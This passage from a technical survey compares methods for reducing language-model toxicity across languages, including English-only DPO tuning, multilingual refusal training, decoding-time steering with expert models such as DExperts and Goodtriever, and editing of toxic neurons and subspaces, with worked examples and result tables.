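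Suppose training instead halves the probability of the civil continuation and divides that of the rejected one by 1,000. The loss is lower still, at 0.43, even though the civil continuation has become less likely. The DPO loss falls as the gap between the two responses widens, so probability can move to text that appears in neither. That text may be civil but odd, which is one way a detoxified model can lose fluency.

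### English pairs tested in 17 languages

Li and colleagues applied DPO to six multilingual or mainly English models, using 24,576 English prompts that each had a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They then gave the models RTP-LX prompts in 17 languages and collected 25 continuations of each. The table shows averages across the languages. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the continuations, and lower perplexity usually means more fluent text. Diversity is the share of distinct word pairs among a prompt's continuations.

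| Model | Weights trained | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | All | 46.8% → 3.9% | 18.7 → 23.7 | 0.83 → 0.81 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | All | 45.6% → 6.3% | 18.6 → 25.4 | 0.82 → 0.82 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | Adapters | 49.2% → 14.5% | 19.1 → 21.6 | 0.81 → 0.81 |
| Llama 2 7B | Adapters | 55.5% → 21.4% | 14.3 → 17.0 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| Llama 3 8B | Adapters | 64.2% → 20.1% | 16.3 → 19.9 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
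| Aya-23 8B | Adapters | 56.8% → 23.2% | 15.8 → 18.3 | 0.78 → 0.66 |

Tuning on English examples clearly reduced toxicity in other languages. The reduction was much larger in mGPT than in Llama 3, but the training method may explain much of this gap. Li and colleagues trained all of mGPT's weights, whereas for the larger models, including Llama 3, they froze the original weights and trained adapters, small sets of added weights that made up less than 2% of the total. When they tuned the smaller BLOOM model both ways, the version with adapters stayed more toxic. After tuning, Llama 3 still produced at least one toxic continuation for a fifth of prompts.

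Perplexity rose in every model. Some of this increase is hard to avoid, because around 40% of the RTP-LX prompts contain toxic words, and the most predictable way to continue an insult is with more insults. A model that changes the subject writes less predictable text even if the grammar is perfect. After a threatening prompt, for instance, the tuned mGPT continued as though the threat were a quotation in a news report. A higher learning rate lowered toxicity further but also raised perplexity further. Diversity fell most in Aya-23, whose continuations of the same prompt became noticeably more alike. General ability seems to have been little affected, since BLOOM 7.1B's scores on three knowledge and reasoning tests changed by less than one point in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese.

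Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, and most in languages related to English, such as Spanish, Dutch and Swedish. Li and colleagues could partly predict the size of the drop from bilingual sentence retrieval. This test uses 200 prompts in both English and another language, such as Hindi. Software matches each Hindi prompt to the English prompt with the most similar vector in the model, and retrieval accuracy is the share of prompts matched to the correct translation. High accuracy means that the model represents the two languages in similar ways.

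The correlation between retrieval accuracy and the percentage drop in expected maximum toxicity was 0.73 in mGPT and ranged from 0.59 to 0.78 in three other models. In mGPT, it accounts for about half of the variation between languages, so retrieval accuracy is a useful guide but not a substitute for testing. Measuring it requires only translated sentences, so a developer can estimate how well English tuning will transfer before doing the tuning. The cause of the correlation is less certain, because the languages with the smallest drops also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data.

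### Is English data enough?

If English pairs work everywhere, developers can skip translating or collecting pairs in dozens of languages. Tuning on them is cheap as well, taking Li and colleagues less than 12 hours for the small models and about a day for the larger ones. The argument that English is enough depends on five premises:

1. A model represents toxicity in features that its languages share.
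2. Tuning on English pairs weakens those features, and not only the English words attached to them.
3. Text in the target language activates the shared features strongly enough for the change to matter.
4. The model can still write that language as well as before.
5. The insults that hurt speakers of that language resemble English ones closely enough.

The drops in toxicity across 17 languages support the premises about shared features. So does the finding that tuning mGPT on English data lowered the activity of the same internal units in many languages. The other premises have weaker support.

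*Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* tested English tuning on four newer chat models: two Aya models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. DPO on the same English pairs reduced toxicity in all four, in English and in other languages. Supervised fine-tuning on 95,000 non-toxic comments made the models more toxic, as did supervised fine-tuning on just the preferred continuations from the DPO pairs. Since DPO used the same preferred continuations, the last result suggests that the models also need to be trained on the rejected ones to learn to avoid abuse.

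The experiment also casts doubt on the premise about writing ability. The models whose toxicity fell most also had the worst side effects. Both Aya models became less fluent, and Llama 3.1 more often replied in the wrong language. After tuning, its continuation of one German prompt was no longer toxic but was in another language. The experiment measured fluency on harmless sentences such as "The door was already open", so toxic prompts can't explain the loss of fluency. Diversity, however, increased, contrary to what Li and colleagues found in their larger models.

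English tuning also transferred best to different languages in the two experiments. Dutch was among the languages that improved most in mGPT but improved little in the chat models. Similarity between sentence vectors predicted transfer only in Gemma 2 and its base version. The amount of web text in a language was a better predictor, with moderate correlations between 0.4 and 0.6 in all but the Aya models. The paper recommends tuning in the language that people will use, especially when that language has little pretraining data.

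English may not be the best single language to train on. Beniwal and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 300 neutral sentences in one language and measured its toxicity in several languages. The table shows the change in average toxicity score on the 0-to-100 scale, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Training language | Aya Expanse 8B | BLOOM 7.1B | mT5-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | −10.4 | −8.4 | −14.7 |
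| German | −9.3 | −7.1 | −14.6 |
| Arabic | −2.3 | −2.8 | −14.2 |
| Russian | −0.5 | −7.5 | −14.4 |
| English | +2.0 | −0.1 | −14.7 |
| Chinese | +8.2 | −5.3 | −14.6 |
| Hindi | +9.6 | +3.6 | −14.9 |

In Aya Expanse, Spanish and German helped across languages, but English did not. The paper's text reports a 2.34-point improvement for English, but its table lists that figure for Arabic. Beniwal and colleagues attribute the pattern to similar scripts and each language's share of the pretraining data. That explanation doesn't fit English well, since English shares its script with Spanish and German and usually has more pretraining text than either.

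Part of the drop in toxicity after Spanish training may come from text that no longer makes much sense, since the training raised Aya Expanse's average perplexity from 36 to 121. On harmless prompts, Aya Expanse became more toxic whichever language it was trained on, and English training doubled its toxicity score from 10.5 to 21.0. In mT5, every training language worked equally well, which suggests that the training changed how the model handles the instruction to complete a sentence, regardless of what it learned about rudeness. The results for individual test languages are harder to trust than these averages because they include Amharic, which Perspective API does not support, and leave out Chinese.

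These experiments show that English tuning transfers to other languages with some methods but not with others. They do not show that English preference pairs fail, because Beniwal and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, the method that also raised toxicity in the chat models.

### A refusal experiment in 12 languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (June 2026) tests whether training in English is enough to teach refusals. The researchers started with two Llama 3.1 models whose refusals other developers had removed by editing the weights. They used DPO to teach the models to refuse again, with pairs in which the preferred response was a refusal and the rejected one usually helped with a harmful request. They had 2,889 pairs in each of 12 European languages and compared different mixtures of those languages. The table gives the share of prompts that drew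 a harmful response, averaged over the languages in each test.

| Languages in training | 8B, new refusal test | 8B, RTP-LX | 8B, PolygloToxicityPrompts | 70B, new refusal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 59.4% | 18.1% | 19.3% | 67.9% |
| All 12 | 3.5% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Six high-resource languages | 3.2% | 1.6% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| English only | 2.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| All except English | 2.1% | 1.6% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

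For the 8-billion-parameter model, English-only training worked best of the four mixtures on RTP-LX, but training on the six high-resource languages worked better on PolygloToxicityPrompts. After English-only training, the low-resource languages had an especially low rate on RTP-LX, 0.4%. (The paper's text gives 0.99%, but its table shows that this is the average for all 12 languages.) All these differences are small compared with the drop from the untrained model.

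The paper's conclusion that training in English is not enough rests mainly on results from the 70-billion-parameter model. After English-only training, that model answered 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. After training in all 12 languages, the rates were 1.5% and 0.7%. But the 12-language mixture had 12 times as many pairs, so the extra data may account for some of the improvement. A run with 2,889 pairs spread over the 12 languages would separate the effect of adding languages from the effect of adding data.

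The smaller model transferred refusals better than the larger one, which seems odd. A likely reason is that it often stopped using the prompt's language. After English-only training, it answered Slovak requests in Slovak only 23% of the time, compared with 99% for the larger model. If a model has learned to refuse in English, switching to English may make refusing easier. A Slovak speaker is then protected from a harmful answer but gets a refusal they may not be able to read.

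English was nevertheless a much better starting point than a language the model handles poorly. When the researchers trained the smaller model on one language at a time, it gave harmful answers to an average of 2.5% of requests after training in English and 20.8% after training in Latvian. The Latvian-trained model still answered 35% of English requests harmfully.

The experiment may make refusals look easier to transfer than they are, for two reasons. First, Llama 3.1 had already learned to refuse before that behaviour was removed, and restoring it may be easier than teaching it from scratch. Second, guard models judged the answers, with GPT-4o Mini settling disagreements. One of the guard models, Llama Guard 3, has a policy that covers hazards but not rudeness, so a low rate on RTP-LX does not mean that the model stopped insulting people.

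The experiments support only the claim that English preference pairs substantially reduce toxicity in languages that the model already handles well. They barely test the premise about local insults, because RTP-LX consists mainly of adapted English prompts and Li and colleagues did not measure the effect on culture-specific toxicity. A reasonable plan for a Dutch chatbot is to start with English pairs, add some that Dutch speakers wrote, including insults that wish a disease on someone, and check that the tuned model still replies in Dutch.

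### Why civility may transfer better than refusal

Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work in which preference tuning against malicious instructions transferred poorly, even from English to Chinese. Continuing a hostile sentence without abuse is a different task, in which the model only has to make a group of related words less likely at each step. Those words mean similar things across languages, and almost any other continuation counts as a success.

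Refusing requires more of the model. It has to recognise harm in a request that may be polite and contain no suspicious words, decline instead of answering as it usually would, and produce a sensible refusal in the user's language. Transfer can fail at recognising the harm or at switching from answering to declining. The earlier comparison of refusals in Arabic and Swahili was an example of the second problem, if the model did still recognise the harmful requests in Swahili, as the study claimed.

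This explanation is plausible, but researchers have not yet tested the two tasks under equal conditions. Toxicity studies that use Perspective API mostly cover languages it supports, while many refusal studies include Swahili, Javanese or Zulu. Refusal could look harder to transfer partly because researchers test it in harder languages. In the 12 European languages, English refusals transferred quite well to the smaller Llama model. To compare the tasks fairly, researchers could tune one model on English pairs for both tasks and measure toxicity and refusals in the same languages, including some with very little data.

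### Safety lost through later training

Companies and researchers often train a released model further to teach it a subject, a style or another language, and this can undo earlier safety training. Dan and colleagues describe work by Poppi and colleagues (2025) in which training on a small toxic dataset in one language caused safety to collapse in others. The damage spread because some of the weights that matter for safety are shared between languages. Harm can therefore transfer between languages, just as detoxification does.

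Harmless data can weaken safeguards too. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), whose work Dan and colleagues also summarise, trained models to use a low-resource language on data with no harmful examples, and the models became worse at refusing harmful requests. This matters most for communities that commercial developers neglect. A university group that adapts an open model to its own language may improve the model's grammar while weakening its safeguards, and may have no safety test in that language to detect the problem.

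One possible reason is that DPO leaves much of a model's knowledge of abuse in place. Li and colleagues cite evidence that the tuned model can still produce toxic text and has only learned to avoid activating the relevant features. Later training for another purpose could change the same weights and accidentally undo this avoidance.

Training on a safer model's responses can make a model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve three open models by distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". They used supervised fine-tuning to train the students on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They then used GPT-4o to judge the students' responses to MultiJail.

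| Student model | Unsafe responses before | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The teacher gave unsafe answers on only 3.1% of the same test, yet all three students gave unsafe answers more often after training on its answers. The change in Llama 3 was too small to distinguish from chance. The increases in Gemma 2 and Qwen3 persisted across training runs with different random starting points. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of adapters gave almost the same unsafe rate (19.8%), and three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe.

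Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the teacher's more nuanced answers. By an automatic count, 57% of its responses were simple refusals, but 33% were borderline cases, such as a careful discussion of a sensitive historical subject. A strong model can keep such an answer within safe limits, but a student that only imitates the wording may learn to engage with harmful prompts. After training on only the simple refusals, Llama 3 and Qwen3 were safer than before any training, while Gemma 2 was still less safe. This is good evidence that the choice of examples matters. However, leaving out about 43% of the answers also shortened the training, so a comparison with a random sample of the same size would make the explanation more convincing.

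The models still lost other abilities when trained on cleaner data. Llama 3's accuracy on a test of school mathematics fell from 70.4% to 62.6% after training on all the answers, and to 61.5% after training on only the simple refusals. The other two student models also scored lower than before with either set of training data.

Some of the added risk came from better comprehension. Before training, 87% of Qwen3's responses to Swahili requests were irrelevant or unintelligible. Afterwards it gave fewer such responses but more unsafe ones, although the training data contained no Swahili. Llama 3, by contrast, gave more safe responses and fewer nonsensical ones in Javanese, which was also missing from the data. Developers who train a model further therefore need to retest it in languages missing from the training data and count nonsensical responses separately from refusals, because a model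 that starts to understand a language may also start to answer harmful requests in it.

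## Steering word choice during generation

Unlike tuning, decoding-time steering changes the probabilities of each next token while the model generates text, so developers can use it on models too large to retrain. Three designs from 2019 to 2021, PPLM, GeDi and DExperts, still define the approach. Their developers tested them in English on GPT-2 and a small GPT-3 model, so the results are dated.

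### From scores to probabilities

For every token in its vocabulary, a model computes a score, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = e^(score of the token) / (sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

Software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, usually after discarding the least likely tokens. Lowering a token's score by 2 divides its probability relative to any other token's by e², or about 7.4.

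PPLM, from *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), changes the model's activations before the model computes these scores. It attaches a small toxicity classifier to the activations. At each step, it computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the stored activations would most reduce the toxicity that the classifier detects. It moves the activations in that direction, usually three to ten times, and then has the model compute new scores. On its own, this produces odd text that merely satisfies the classifier, so PPLM also keeps the new probabilities close to the original ones. Unlike methods that add one fixed vector to the activations, PPLM computes a new change for every token.

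*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) adjusts the main model's token probabilities without changing its activations. It uses a second, smaller language model trained to predict text in either a clean mode or a toxic mode. For each candidate token, GeDi compares how probable the text, including that token, is in the two modes, and uses Bayes' rule to convert the comparison into a probability that the text is clean. If the text is three times as probable in clean mode, and clean and toxic text are equally common, that probability is 3/4. GeDi then multiplies the main model's probability for the token by this number, raised to a power that sets the steering strength. The smaller model needs only two passes to score the whole vocabulary, whereas an ordinary classifier would have to process tens of thousands of candidate texts.

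DExperts uses two extra language models. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tune an expert on clean comments and an anti-expert on toxic ones. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the scores from the main model, the expert and the anti-expert, the new probabilities are

softmax(z + a(z⁺ − z⁻))

where a sets the strength. GeDi's multiplier can never exceed 1, so it hardly distinguishes between two words that are both clearly clean. DExperts has no such ceiling and can strongly promote a word that the expert rates much higher than the anti-expert does.

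### Three tokens

Suppose a model is choosing between a slur, a neutral word and a mild insult, and a = 1.

| Token | Main model z | Expert z⁺ | Anti-expert z⁻ | New score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Neutral word | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Mild insult | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

The neutral word goes from second most likely to most likely by a clear margin. The slur's score falls by 2 and the mild insult's by 1, but the two words end up equally likely because the slur started higher.

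An 11% chance of a slur is still high, because if the same choice came up once in each of 25 continuations, the chance of at least one containing the slur would be 94%. With a = 2, the slur's probability falls to about 1%, and the chance of at least one in 25 continuations falls to 24%. Liu and colleagues used a = 2 in their main tests.

### The English results

Liu and colleagues compared the three designs on 10,000 harmless prompts from RealToxicityPrompts (1,000 for PPLM, because it was slow). They also tested ordinary tuning, training GPT-2 further on the least toxic 2% of a web collection.

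| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unchanged | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| Further training on clean text | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts without the clean expert | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts, large experts | 12.8% | 32.4 |
| DExperts, small experts | 11.8% | 38.2 |

PPLM did little to reduce toxicity, although its developers had reported that toxic samples fell from 63.6% to 4.6% on text strings designed to provoke racism. On three ordinary prompts that each named an ethnic or religious group, they found that toxicity fell for two and rose from 8% to 10% for the third.

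GeDi's high perplexity suggests that its text is clumsy, but people who rated 100 samples for Krause and colleagues found its writing no worse than GPT-2's. The perplexity and the ratings came from different teams, which used different prompts and sampling settings, so both results may be right.

Human raters also found DExperts less toxic than unchanged GPT-2, but by less than the table might suggest. They rated its text as less toxic than GPT-2's 10% more often than the reverse. Some of the gap between the human and automatic results is expected because raters compared single continuations, while toxicity probability depends on the most toxic of 25. The automatic scores may also overstate the improvement, because they came from Jigsaw's Perspective tool and the experts were trained on comments that people had labelled for Jigsaw.

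### What breaks in other languages

The first obstacle is the shortage of toxic and clean text for training the experts. The English results are somewhat encouraging, because Liu and colleagues reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level with only roughly 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training. But GPT-2 already wrote fluent English, so it only had to learn a tone from the comments. A model that writes poor Hausa would also have to learn the language from its training comments.

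The clean and toxic comments also need to come from similar sources. Subtracting one expert's scores from the other's cancels whatever the two have in common, such as the informal style of forum posts. If the only clean Hausa text is news and the only toxic text is tweets, the difference reflects style as well as toxicity. Steering then makes a friendly chat read more like a news bulletin, and it can also penalise dialect.

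GeDi and DExperts combine scores token by token, so the models they combine must share a vocabulary. If token 500 is "house" in one model and part of a Hindi word in another, adding their scores makes no sense. So a developer can't use a good Hindi expert from an unrelated model family. PPLM avoids this problem because its classifier takes the main model's activations as input, but the classifier has to be retrained for each model.

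Even with a shared vocabulary, an insult may be split into harmless-looking pieces. Suppose the tokenizer splits "bewakoof" ("fool" in Hindi) into "be", "wak" and "oof". Penalising "be" would also suppress the English word and every other word that starts with that token. Once the model has written "bewak", the insult is obvious, but "oof" may have a probability of 98%, and lowering its score by 2 only reduces that to about 87%. DExperts has even less effect here because it first discards unlikely tokens, and if only "oof" is left, its probability is 100% whatever the experts' scores.

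Such splitting appears to be common. In *From One to Many*, which compared Perspective's scores for translated sentences, the same toxic comments took 118,000 tokens in English and 305,000 in Hindi.

Steering can be counterproductive when a model code-switches mid-sentence. Suppose a model has written "My boss is a complete" and gives "idiot" a probability of 40%, "bewakoof" 10% and "professional" 50%, with each word counted as one token for simplicity. English experts lower the score of "idiot" by 2. They were trained on little text containing "bewakoof", so they rate it about equally and leave its score unchanged. Steering reduces the probability of "idiot" to 8% but raises that of "bewakoof" to 15%. This makes an insult less likely overall but a Hindi insult more likely.

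### Retrieval against experts in nine languages

*Goodtriever* (2023) replaces the two experts with two searchable collections of text, one toxic and one clean. As the model generates text, software finds the most similar passages in each collection and checks which tokens came next. The two resulting sets of scores replace z⁺ and z⁻ in the DExperts rule. To cover a new insult, a developer adds examples to the toxic collection, without training anything. In English, Goodtriever worked about as well as the best earlier method and took 43% less time to generate text.

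*From One to Many* (2024), by the same research group, compared Goodtriever with DExperts on mGPT, the small multilingual model that Li and colleagues later detoxified with preference tuning. The paper describes this as a comparison of retrieval with fine-tuning, but only the experts in DExperts are fine-tuned. Both methods steer the main model without changing it.

The researchers machine-translated 600 English template sentences, such as "I'm currently an upper-class man", and scored 25 continuations of each with Perspective. The six high-resource languages were English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. The table gives the drop in expected maximum toxicity relative to unsteered mGPT. This comparison reduces the effect of Perspective scoring different languages on different scales.

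| Text for the experts or collections | Languages tested | Goodtriever | DExperts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments written in each language | Six high-resource | 38% | 28% |
| The same English comments, machine-translated | Six high-resource | 44% | 32% |
| The same English comments, machine-translated | Arabic, Hindi, Korean | 31% | About 12% |

Goodtriever has the best result in every row, but its lead depends on using the same comments in every language. When the researchers translated a different set of comments into each language, DExperts' reduction in toxicity in Arabic, Hindi and Korean rose to 43%, while Goodtriever did worse than before. The experts could apply what they learned from a Russian comment to Korean because one set of weights handles both languages. Retrieval has no comparable way to combine lessons across languages. With only English data, DExperts also lowered toxicity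 in the other five high-resource languages about three times as much as Goodtriever did. A developer with varied data in several languages therefore has good reason to prefer experts, while one who needs to make frequent corrections has reason to prefer retrieval.

Surprisingly, translated comments worked better than original ones, even though translation usually lowered their toxicity scores. The researchers think the most likely reason is that Perspective was trained partly on translated English. In that case, steering with translations removes the kind of toxicity that Perspective detects best, and a Portuguese speaker might notice less improvement than the scores show. Arabic, Hindi and Korean had no original comments, so the experts for these languages were trained on few local insults. None of the nine languages tested is low-resource.

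Goodtriever worked about as well on a version of mGPT ten times as large, reducing expected maximum toxicity from 0.46 to 0.30. More than doubling the size of the collections barely helped.

### Few tests since 2024

There seem to be hardly any multilingual tests of these methods from 2025 or 2026. The survey by Dan and colleagues cites none for steering with experts, and the newer experiments with DExperts are in English.

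Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated the DExperts experiment with the smallest GPT-2. DExperts reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to zero on RealToxicityPrompts, but 1.5% were toxic on ToxiGen prompts, which express prejudice without slurs. They conclude that the method is brittle against implicit hate. The evidence is weak because they report no figure for unsteered GPT-2 on ToxiGen. Perspective also often misses implied insults, so the true share may be higher than 1.5%.

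They also found that steering took longer on the ToxiGen prompts, 3.2 seconds compared with 2.0, and suggest that difficult text requires more processing. A simpler explanation is that they let the system generate 30 tokens on these prompts instead of 20. DExperts does about the same amount of computation for each token, so 30 tokens should take about 3 seconds.

An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, try to do without trained experts. They build a table of how much more often each token appears in one kind of text than in others. At each step, they take the 100 likeliest tokens and raise the scores of the half most typical of the desired kind. This could suit a language with some labelled comments but no good small model. However, the table is fixed, so "oof" gets the same score after "bewak" as anywhere else, and insults split across tokens would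 remain a problem. Their toxicity test on Llama models measured how often the output matched a requested class, toxic or non-toxic, which does not show how much the method would reduce toxicity in normal use. On this test, DExperts had a slightly higher F1 (0.585 against 0.552), but the new method was slightly more accurate.

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) uses an idea close to PPLM's. It estimates how small changes to the vectors that represent the input would affect toxicity, then moves the vectors in the less toxic direction.

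### Steering compared with tuning

Steering adds computation to every token, whereas tuning requires a lot of computation once. In the GeDi experiments, GPT-2 took 0.060 seconds per token on its own, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM. DExperts runs three models instead of one. Surana and colleagues measured a tenfold slowdown, but three models of equal size should need only about three times the computation, so much of the delay probably came from their software. Small experts need less computation and removed as much toxicity as large ones in the original tests.

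Suppose tuning takes 12 hours on one machine, and steering triples the computation for each token. Text that the unsteered model could write in six hours would take 18 hours with steering, and those 12 extra hours equal the time needed for tuning. A busy chatbot soon generates more text than that, so tuning uses less computation overall. Steering makes more sense for a model with few users, or for testing a policy before tuning on it.

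Steering is easier to undo than tuning. Setting a to 0 restores the original model exactly, and a developer can choose a different strength for each language or turn steering off where the experts are bad. Tuning is also reversible if the developer keeps the old weights or trained only removable adapters, but adjusting its strength usually means training again. Steering requires access to the model's scores, so a user who receives only finished text from a chatbot can't steer it this way. Partial access can be enough. OpenAI's service gave Liu and colleagues scores for only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and they still cut GPT-3's toxicity probability from 51.5% to 11.1%.

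Both approaches make text less predictable. In the GPT-2 comparison, DExperts with large experts raised perplexity by 27% and further training on clean text raised it by 23%, but DExperts removed far more toxicity. Preference tuning is a stronger alternative to steering, since it removed most of mGPT's toxicity for a similar rise in perplexity. That result can't be compared directly with the steering results for mGPT, because many of the prompts in the tuning experiment were toxic, while *From One to Many* used mostly harmless template sentences.

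## Editing a model's internal representations

Representation editing changes the internal vectors from which a model computes its token scores, whereas expert models such as those in DExperts adjust the scores afterward. If a model represents toxicity in roughly the same way in every language, weakening that representation once could make its output less toxic in all of them.

### Probes and toxic directions

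Every layer of a model produces an activation vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token. The vectors of toxic sentences tend to lie apart from those of harmless sentences. Researchers call the direction from the harmless group to the toxic group a toxic direction.

A linear probe is a small classifier that finds such a direction. It computes

score = σ(w·h + b)

where h is an activation vector. The formula is the same as for the classification head of an encoder, but training changes only w and b and leaves the model as it was. A probe therefore tests what the model already represents. Dividing w by its length gives a direction d of length 1, and h·d measures how far an activation extends in that direction. Developers can also find d without a probe, by subtracting the average activation for harmless sentences from the average for toxic ones.

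They can then use the same direction to reduce toxicity, by replacing h with

h − (h·d)d

This removes the part of the activation that lies along d and keeps everything at right angles to it.

Suppose an activation h has only two numbers, one for insult and one for strong emotion. Insults in the training data are often angry, so the probe learns a direction that mixes the two, d = (0.8, 0.6). The probe's score is σ(2(h·d) − 3).

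| Text | h | h·d | Probe score | h after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An angry insult | (3, 1) | 3.0 | 0.95 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| A football fan's delight at a win | (0, 2) | 1.2 | 0.35 | (−0.96, 1.28) |

The subtraction removes most of the insult, but it also removes about a third of the emotion from the fan's message, which contained no insult. Afterwards h·d is 0 for every text, so the probe scores them all 0.05. Developers therefore can't use the same probe to check whether the edit worked.

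A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the probe's direction when generating text. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations along that direction and see whether the text changes.

### Temporary and permanent edits

Software applies an activation edit while the model processes each token, and the model reverts to its original behavior as soon as the software stops. The edit can also depend on the text, for example by subtracting the toxic direction only when the probe's score is high.

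Developers can make the same subtraction permanent by editing the model's weights. Suppose a layer turns its input x into the output Wx, where W is a matrix of weights. Replacing W with (I − ddᵀ)W, where I is the identity matrix, changes the output to Wx − (d·Wx)d. The edit adds no computation and stays in place when other people download the model, but it applies to harmless text too. Preference tuning also changes weights, but it does so gradually, through examples, rather than by a formula.

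Decoding-time steering methods such as DExperts change only the model's final token scores, so they work poorly on insults that the tokenizer splits into pieces, such as "bewakoof". Weakening a toxic feature inside the model could, in principle, make the whole insult less likely before the model generates its first piece.

### Thirty-six neurons in mGPT

Li and colleagues focused on mGPT's feed-forward layers to explain why preference tuning on English pairs had made the model less toxic in 17 languages. These layers consist of many units called neurons, each with a key vector and a value vector. The better the incoming vector matches the key, the higher the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies its value vector by that activation and adds the product to the model's running result. Researchers can compute which tokens a value vector makes more likely.

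They first trained a probe on about 160,000 English comments, of which 15,294 were toxic. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. Calling every comment harmless would be right about 90% of the time, so this accuracy alone is weak evidence that the probe detects toxicity, but its AUC of 0.86 on separate test data shows that it does distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones.

They then compared the probe's direction with the value vectors of all 196,608 neurons and kept the 100 most similar. Of these, 36 were active on average while mGPT continued English prompts from RTP-LX. Many of the 36 promote related words in several languages. For instance, one raises the probability of words about propaganda and corruption in English, German and Russian. The same neurons also respond to toxic prompts in many languages, so both their keys and their values are multilingual.

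Li and colleagues tested whether these neurons cause toxic text by changing their activations. Lowering all 36 reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising four of them made mGPT continue the harmless words "I want to" with sexual content in English, Chinese, French and Spanish.

This suggests how English tuning can work in Hindi. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2, and each unit of activation adds 1 to the score of "idiot" and 0.8 to that of "bewakoof". Training on English pairs can make "idiot" less likely by making the neuron respond less. If its activation falls to 0.5, the score of "idiot" falls by 1.5 and that of "bewakoof" by 1.2, although no training pair contained Hindi. Li and colleagues found lower activations in all 17 languages after tuning. The effect depends on Hindi prompts matching the neuron's key, which fits with toxicity falling less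 in languages that mGPT represents less like English.

The experiment used mGPT, which was already a small model in 2024, and covered only languages that Perspective API supports. For the test of all 36 neurons, the researchers used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. This gives only one continuation per prompt, so they couldn't measure how toxic the worst of 25 continuations would be. They also report no measure of fluency for the edited model, so some of the drop in toxicity could come from text that no longer makes sense.

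### Why silencing neurons may not be enough

*Projecting Out the Malice* reports a much weaker result from a similar experiment. Setting the activations of the 500 most toxic value vectors to zero lowered toxicity by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model. The paper attributes this to other neurons, which can make up for the missing ones. A feed-forward layer adds up value vectors with positive and negative multipliers, so a harmless vector with a negative multiplier can promote swear words.

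The signs of the activations may also explain why mGPT responded so strongly. Subtracting a fixed amount from an activation can make it negative, and a toxic value vector multiplied by a negative activation promotes harmless words. Li and colleagues may therefore have pushed the model away from toxicity as well as removing a source of it. In Qwen3, reversing the signs of activations so that they all pointed away from the toxic direction brought toxicity close to zero. The models and prompts differed, so this explanation is likely but not certain. If it is right, changing the 36 neurons is an effective way to control mGPT's toxicity, but they are not its only source.

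*Projecting Out the Malice* proposes removing a toxic subspace instead, which means a set of several directions and all their combinations. An earlier version of the method appeared in *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025), with tests on models of up to seven billion parameters. The newer version works in four steps:

1. Run 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and find the main directions in which their activations differ at each layer.
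2. Rank these directions by how many of the tokens they promote most are on a list of bad words.
3. Combine the highest-ranked directions into one subspace.
4. Remove that subspace from the feed-forward weights of selected layers, using the same kind of formula as for a single direction.

The table shows results on 1,199 English prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Detoxify, the open classifier, scored the first ten tokens of each continuation.

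| Model | Toxicity, unedited | After DPO | After removing the subspace | Perplexity, unedited → subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.452 | 0.392 | 0.253 | 10.6 → 11.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.469 | 0.292 | 0.214 | 9.7 → 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 | 0.275 | 0.245 | 9.7 → 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.424 | 0.291 | 0.228 | 15.8 → 17.4 |

The edit removed more toxicity than DPO in all four models, using 500 sentence pairs to DPO's 2,000. It also raised perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text by 5% to 15%. Because the test used ordinary text, this rise shows that the models became worse at predicting normal writing, not that they changed the subject after an insult. Removing an equally large random subspace from Qwen3 8B left toxicity at 0.462 and raised perplexity to 13.8, so the choice of directions matters.

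A simpler method did slightly better on Qwen3 8B. When the model checked its own output and tried again if it judged the text harmful, toxicity fell to 0.243 with almost no change in perplexity. Unlike the weight edit, this method requires extra computation for every answer.

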